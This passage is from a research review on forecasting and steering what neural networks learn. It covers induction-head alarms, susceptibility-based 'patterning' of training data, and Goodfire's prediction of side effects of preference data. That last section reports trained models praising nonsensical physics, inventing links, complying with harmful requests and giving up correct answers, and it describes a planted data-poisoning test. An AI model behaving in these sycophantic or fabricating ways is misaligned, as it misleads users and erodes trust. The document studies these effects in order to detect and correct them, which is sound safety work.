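Howe set a stricter standard in forecasting when models become able to continue a repeated sequence, which relies on an induction head. Howe fixed the forecasting rule in advance and tested it on new runs, including runs in which the ability could not appear. Before an induction head forms, another attention head usually learns to look at the preceding token, and Howe used this as the warning sign.

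Thirty small transformers, identical except for their random seeds, acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm based on an internal measure came 975 steps earlier in the median run, and the networks acquired the ability in almost exactly the same order as their alarms. The best possible alarm based on training loss predicted this order equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice. Partial improvement in the networks' behaviour before the jump did not predict when the jump would happen, so frequent behavioural tests alone could not have replaced the internal measure.

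Howe then predicted that the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The prediction was right for all ten runs of a wider network and for nine of ten runs on a new artificial language. But halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. Across 80 runs, the step at which the alarm came was about 84% of the step at which the ability appeared, so Howe replaced the fixed gap with this ratio. Under the new rule, if the alarm comes at step 5,000, the ability should appear at about step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. The rule was right in all five runs at a learning rate not used before.

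Whether false alarms occurred depended on the language. When Howe removed all repetition from the original data, the ability could not form and the alarm never went off. In a language where looking at the preceding token was useful for another reason, the alarm went off in all ten runs in which the ability could not form. Requiring some improvement in behaviour at the same moment removed these false alarms and still gave 1,900 steps' notice.

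This is the best evidence that forecasts of this kind can work, but it concerns a new ability with a known precursor, and Howe acknowledges that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. Howe also tested grokking, where thresholds fitted on arithmetic did not work for images, and vice versa. All these methods forecast the step at which something happens within a run, not how a new run on twice as many examples would end.

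### Susceptibilities

A developer who can foresee an unwanted switch will also want to know which data would prevent it. A susceptibility estimates how a measured property of a trained network would respond to a small change in the training data, such as giving one example slightly more weight.

The calculation does not require retraining. A sampling program makes many slightly altered copies of the network, favouring copies with a low training loss. For each copy it records the property φ and the difference between the copy's loss on x, written ℓ(x), and its average loss L. The susceptibility is

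χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ(x) − L),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together.

Suppose there are only two copies, equally probable. The first has φ = 0.2 and does better than average on x by 0.5. The second has φ = 0.4 and does worse than average by 0.5. The covariance is 0.05, so χ is −0.05. Giving x more weight makes the first copy more probable. If its probability rises from 50% to 52.5%, the average φ falls from 0.300 to 0.295, consistent with the negative χ.

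Wang and Murfet run this calculation backwards, a method they call patterning. They collect the susceptibilities in a table, also written χ, with a row for each property and a column for each example. A small change in the data, Δh, changes the properties by Δμ = χΔh. To get a desired Δμ, they solve for the smallest Δh that would produce it.

### Steering the bracket networks

Wang and Murfet tested patterning on the bracket task, where the theory favours the rule with the lower local learning coefficient. To find strings that would raise one rule's coefficient more than the other's, they measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings in 30 of Li and colleagues' networks. They then compared the three networks closest to Nested with the three closest to Equal-Count.

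Two types of string stood out:

- "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". More of these should make Nested more complex.
- "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind and tend to have more closing than opening brackets along the way, as in "))(())". More of these should make Equal-Count more complex.

Both rules reject almost nested and almost equal strings, so adding these strings to the training data gives no direct evidence for either rule. Wang and Murfet generated about 18,000 almost nested strings and put two copies of each into the 200,000-string dataset in place of ordinary unbalanced strings. They made a second dataset with four copies each of 19,000 almost equal strings. They trained 100 new networks on each dataset and measured the share of separating strings that the networks rejected. This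 share is 0 for a network that follows Equal-Count and 1 for a network that follows Nested.

| Training data | Mean share of separating strings rejected |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | 0.004 |
| More almost equal strings | 0.497 |

With more almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. Also as predicted, the coefficients rose for networks that followed Nested and hardly changed for those that followed Equal-Count.

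The almost equal strings favoured Nested, as intended, but Wang and Murfet had predicted that Equal-Count's coefficient would rise. Instead, both coefficients fell, and Nested's fell much further. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data were too large for a calculation that assumes very small ones. The result may also have been weaker because these strings were already more common. Among 100,000 random strings, about 3,700 are almost equal and only 500 are almost nested.

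The two datasets moved the results in opposite directions, so an arbitrary change to the data would probably not have had the same effect. The experiment shows that a developer can change which solution networks learn without using any examples on which the solutions disagree. It does not show precise control, since the method predicted both outcomes but only one of the mechanisms, and many networks trained on almost equal strings still learned Equal-Count. The method also needs trained networks that already follow each rule.

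Wang and Murfet ran a second experiment on a language model with 3 million weights. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to its induction heads, which were mainly tokens in repeated phrases. Induction heads barely formed when the loss on these tokens was ignored, and formed earlier when it was counted two or four times. The models trained with these changes did worse on the original text.

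The calculations for this experiment took about 500 times as much computing as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the computing needed for training grows roughly with the square of the number of weights, while the computing needed to measure one saved copy grows only in proportion to the number of weights. They also suggest training a separate model to estimate the susceptibilities.

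### What to measure

The result depends on which property and which change in data the researcher chooses. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to generate 16-by-16 grids of varying density in which a connected path of filled cells runs from bottom to top. The overall susceptibility mostly reflected how well the model fitted each density. When the researchers counted only the loss on cells that had to be filled for a path to exist, the susceptibility indicated that the model would learn more about paths from sparser grids. New models did learn to form paths faster when trained on more of the sparse grids, and more slowly when trained on more of the dense ones. The ordinary loss identified the useful data less clearly.

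In another experiment, a transformer predicted the movement of colliding particles. The researchers measured how the loss would respond to more data with strong collisions if only the attention heads could vary. This measure, called the susceptibility, went from positive to negative just as the model's errors on collisions fell sharply, so it confirmed the model's change as it happened but gave no advance warning. The same measure for the whole network showed no sign of the change.

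Most of the computing goes into making the altered copies, so trying many candidate measures adds little to it. Hitchcock and colleagues did not systematically test how much the results depend on the sampling program's settings, and both of their systems are artificial.

### Predicting the effects of preference data

Researchers at Goodfire, a company that sells tools for interpreting models, have tried to predict the unwanted effects of a real preference dataset (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026, *Anatomy of Post-Training*). Before preference training, they run the chosen and rejected responses through the model and use a sparse autoencoder to find features that are more active in one group than the other. They predict that training will strengthen the features that are more active in the chosen responses.

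The researchers tested the prediction method on an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, using the 260,000 preference pairs behind OLMo 3. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how the model changed for features across the whole dataset, and 58% for features tied to particular kinds of prompt. Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, gives only the 90% figure. Both figures come from prompts in the training dataset, so they do not measure how well the method predicts behaviour in new situations.

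The search found pairs in which the chosen response complied with a harmful request presented as fiction, and the trained model did refuse fewer harmful requests. It also found that the data favored responses that praised nonsensical physics theories and responses that gave long lists of links on sensitive topics. The trained model did both, and almost all the links the researchers checked were invented.

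To counter such effects, Bhalla and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward:

r′ = r − λs,

where s measures how strongly a response shows the unwanted feature and λ here sets the size of the penalty. This made several models, with up to 70 billion weights, refuse more harmful requests while keeping much of the gain in general ability. Behaviours tied to particular prompts were harder to change. Of the four that the researchers targeted, only the invented links became significantly less common, and even those did not return to their earlier level.

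To test the method on a known cause, the researchers altered 5% of the data so that the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to one set of test questions. Goodfire reports that the method found the cause and removed the effect. A planted habit is easier to find than one that arises from many weak influences. Scores on Goodfire's general sycophancy tests hardly changed after preference training, whereas Blank and colleagues found that the same data made OLMo 3 much more likely to give up correct answers. The models and tests differed, but a developer who relied on Goodfire's tests could miss that kind of sycophancy. Goodfire also used a fixed dataset, so it did not test whether the method can predict a crossover as n grows.

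### A rival nobody has thought of

Goodfire's method can find some behaviours that nobody would think to test for. One group of preference pairs involved requests for stories in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. The chosen responses described the scene in detail, and the rejected ones were refusals. When Bhalla and colleagues removed these pairs, training still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. They found a much larger group of similar examples in the earlier fine-tuning data, and suspect that related preference pairs strengthened what the model had learned from those examples.

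The fish stories were visible in the data, but a rival solution that agrees with the intended one on every training example produces no unusual group of examples to find. Wang and Murfet suggest that developers could one day require that no part of a model responds to patterns of deception, but someone would first have to supply examples of the pattern. Howe tried a general alarm for internal changes that needed no labelled examples, but it mainly detected the experimenter's own changes to training. It had at first appeared to give 34,200 steps' notice of grokking, but it raised false alarms on new runs.

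A developer could instead train many networks with different seeds and search for inputs on which they disagree, which doesn't require knowing any of the rules they follow. On the original bracket data, this would reveal the split between Equal-Count and Nested. But on the data with more almost nested strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, so comparing them would give almost no sign that another rule was possible.
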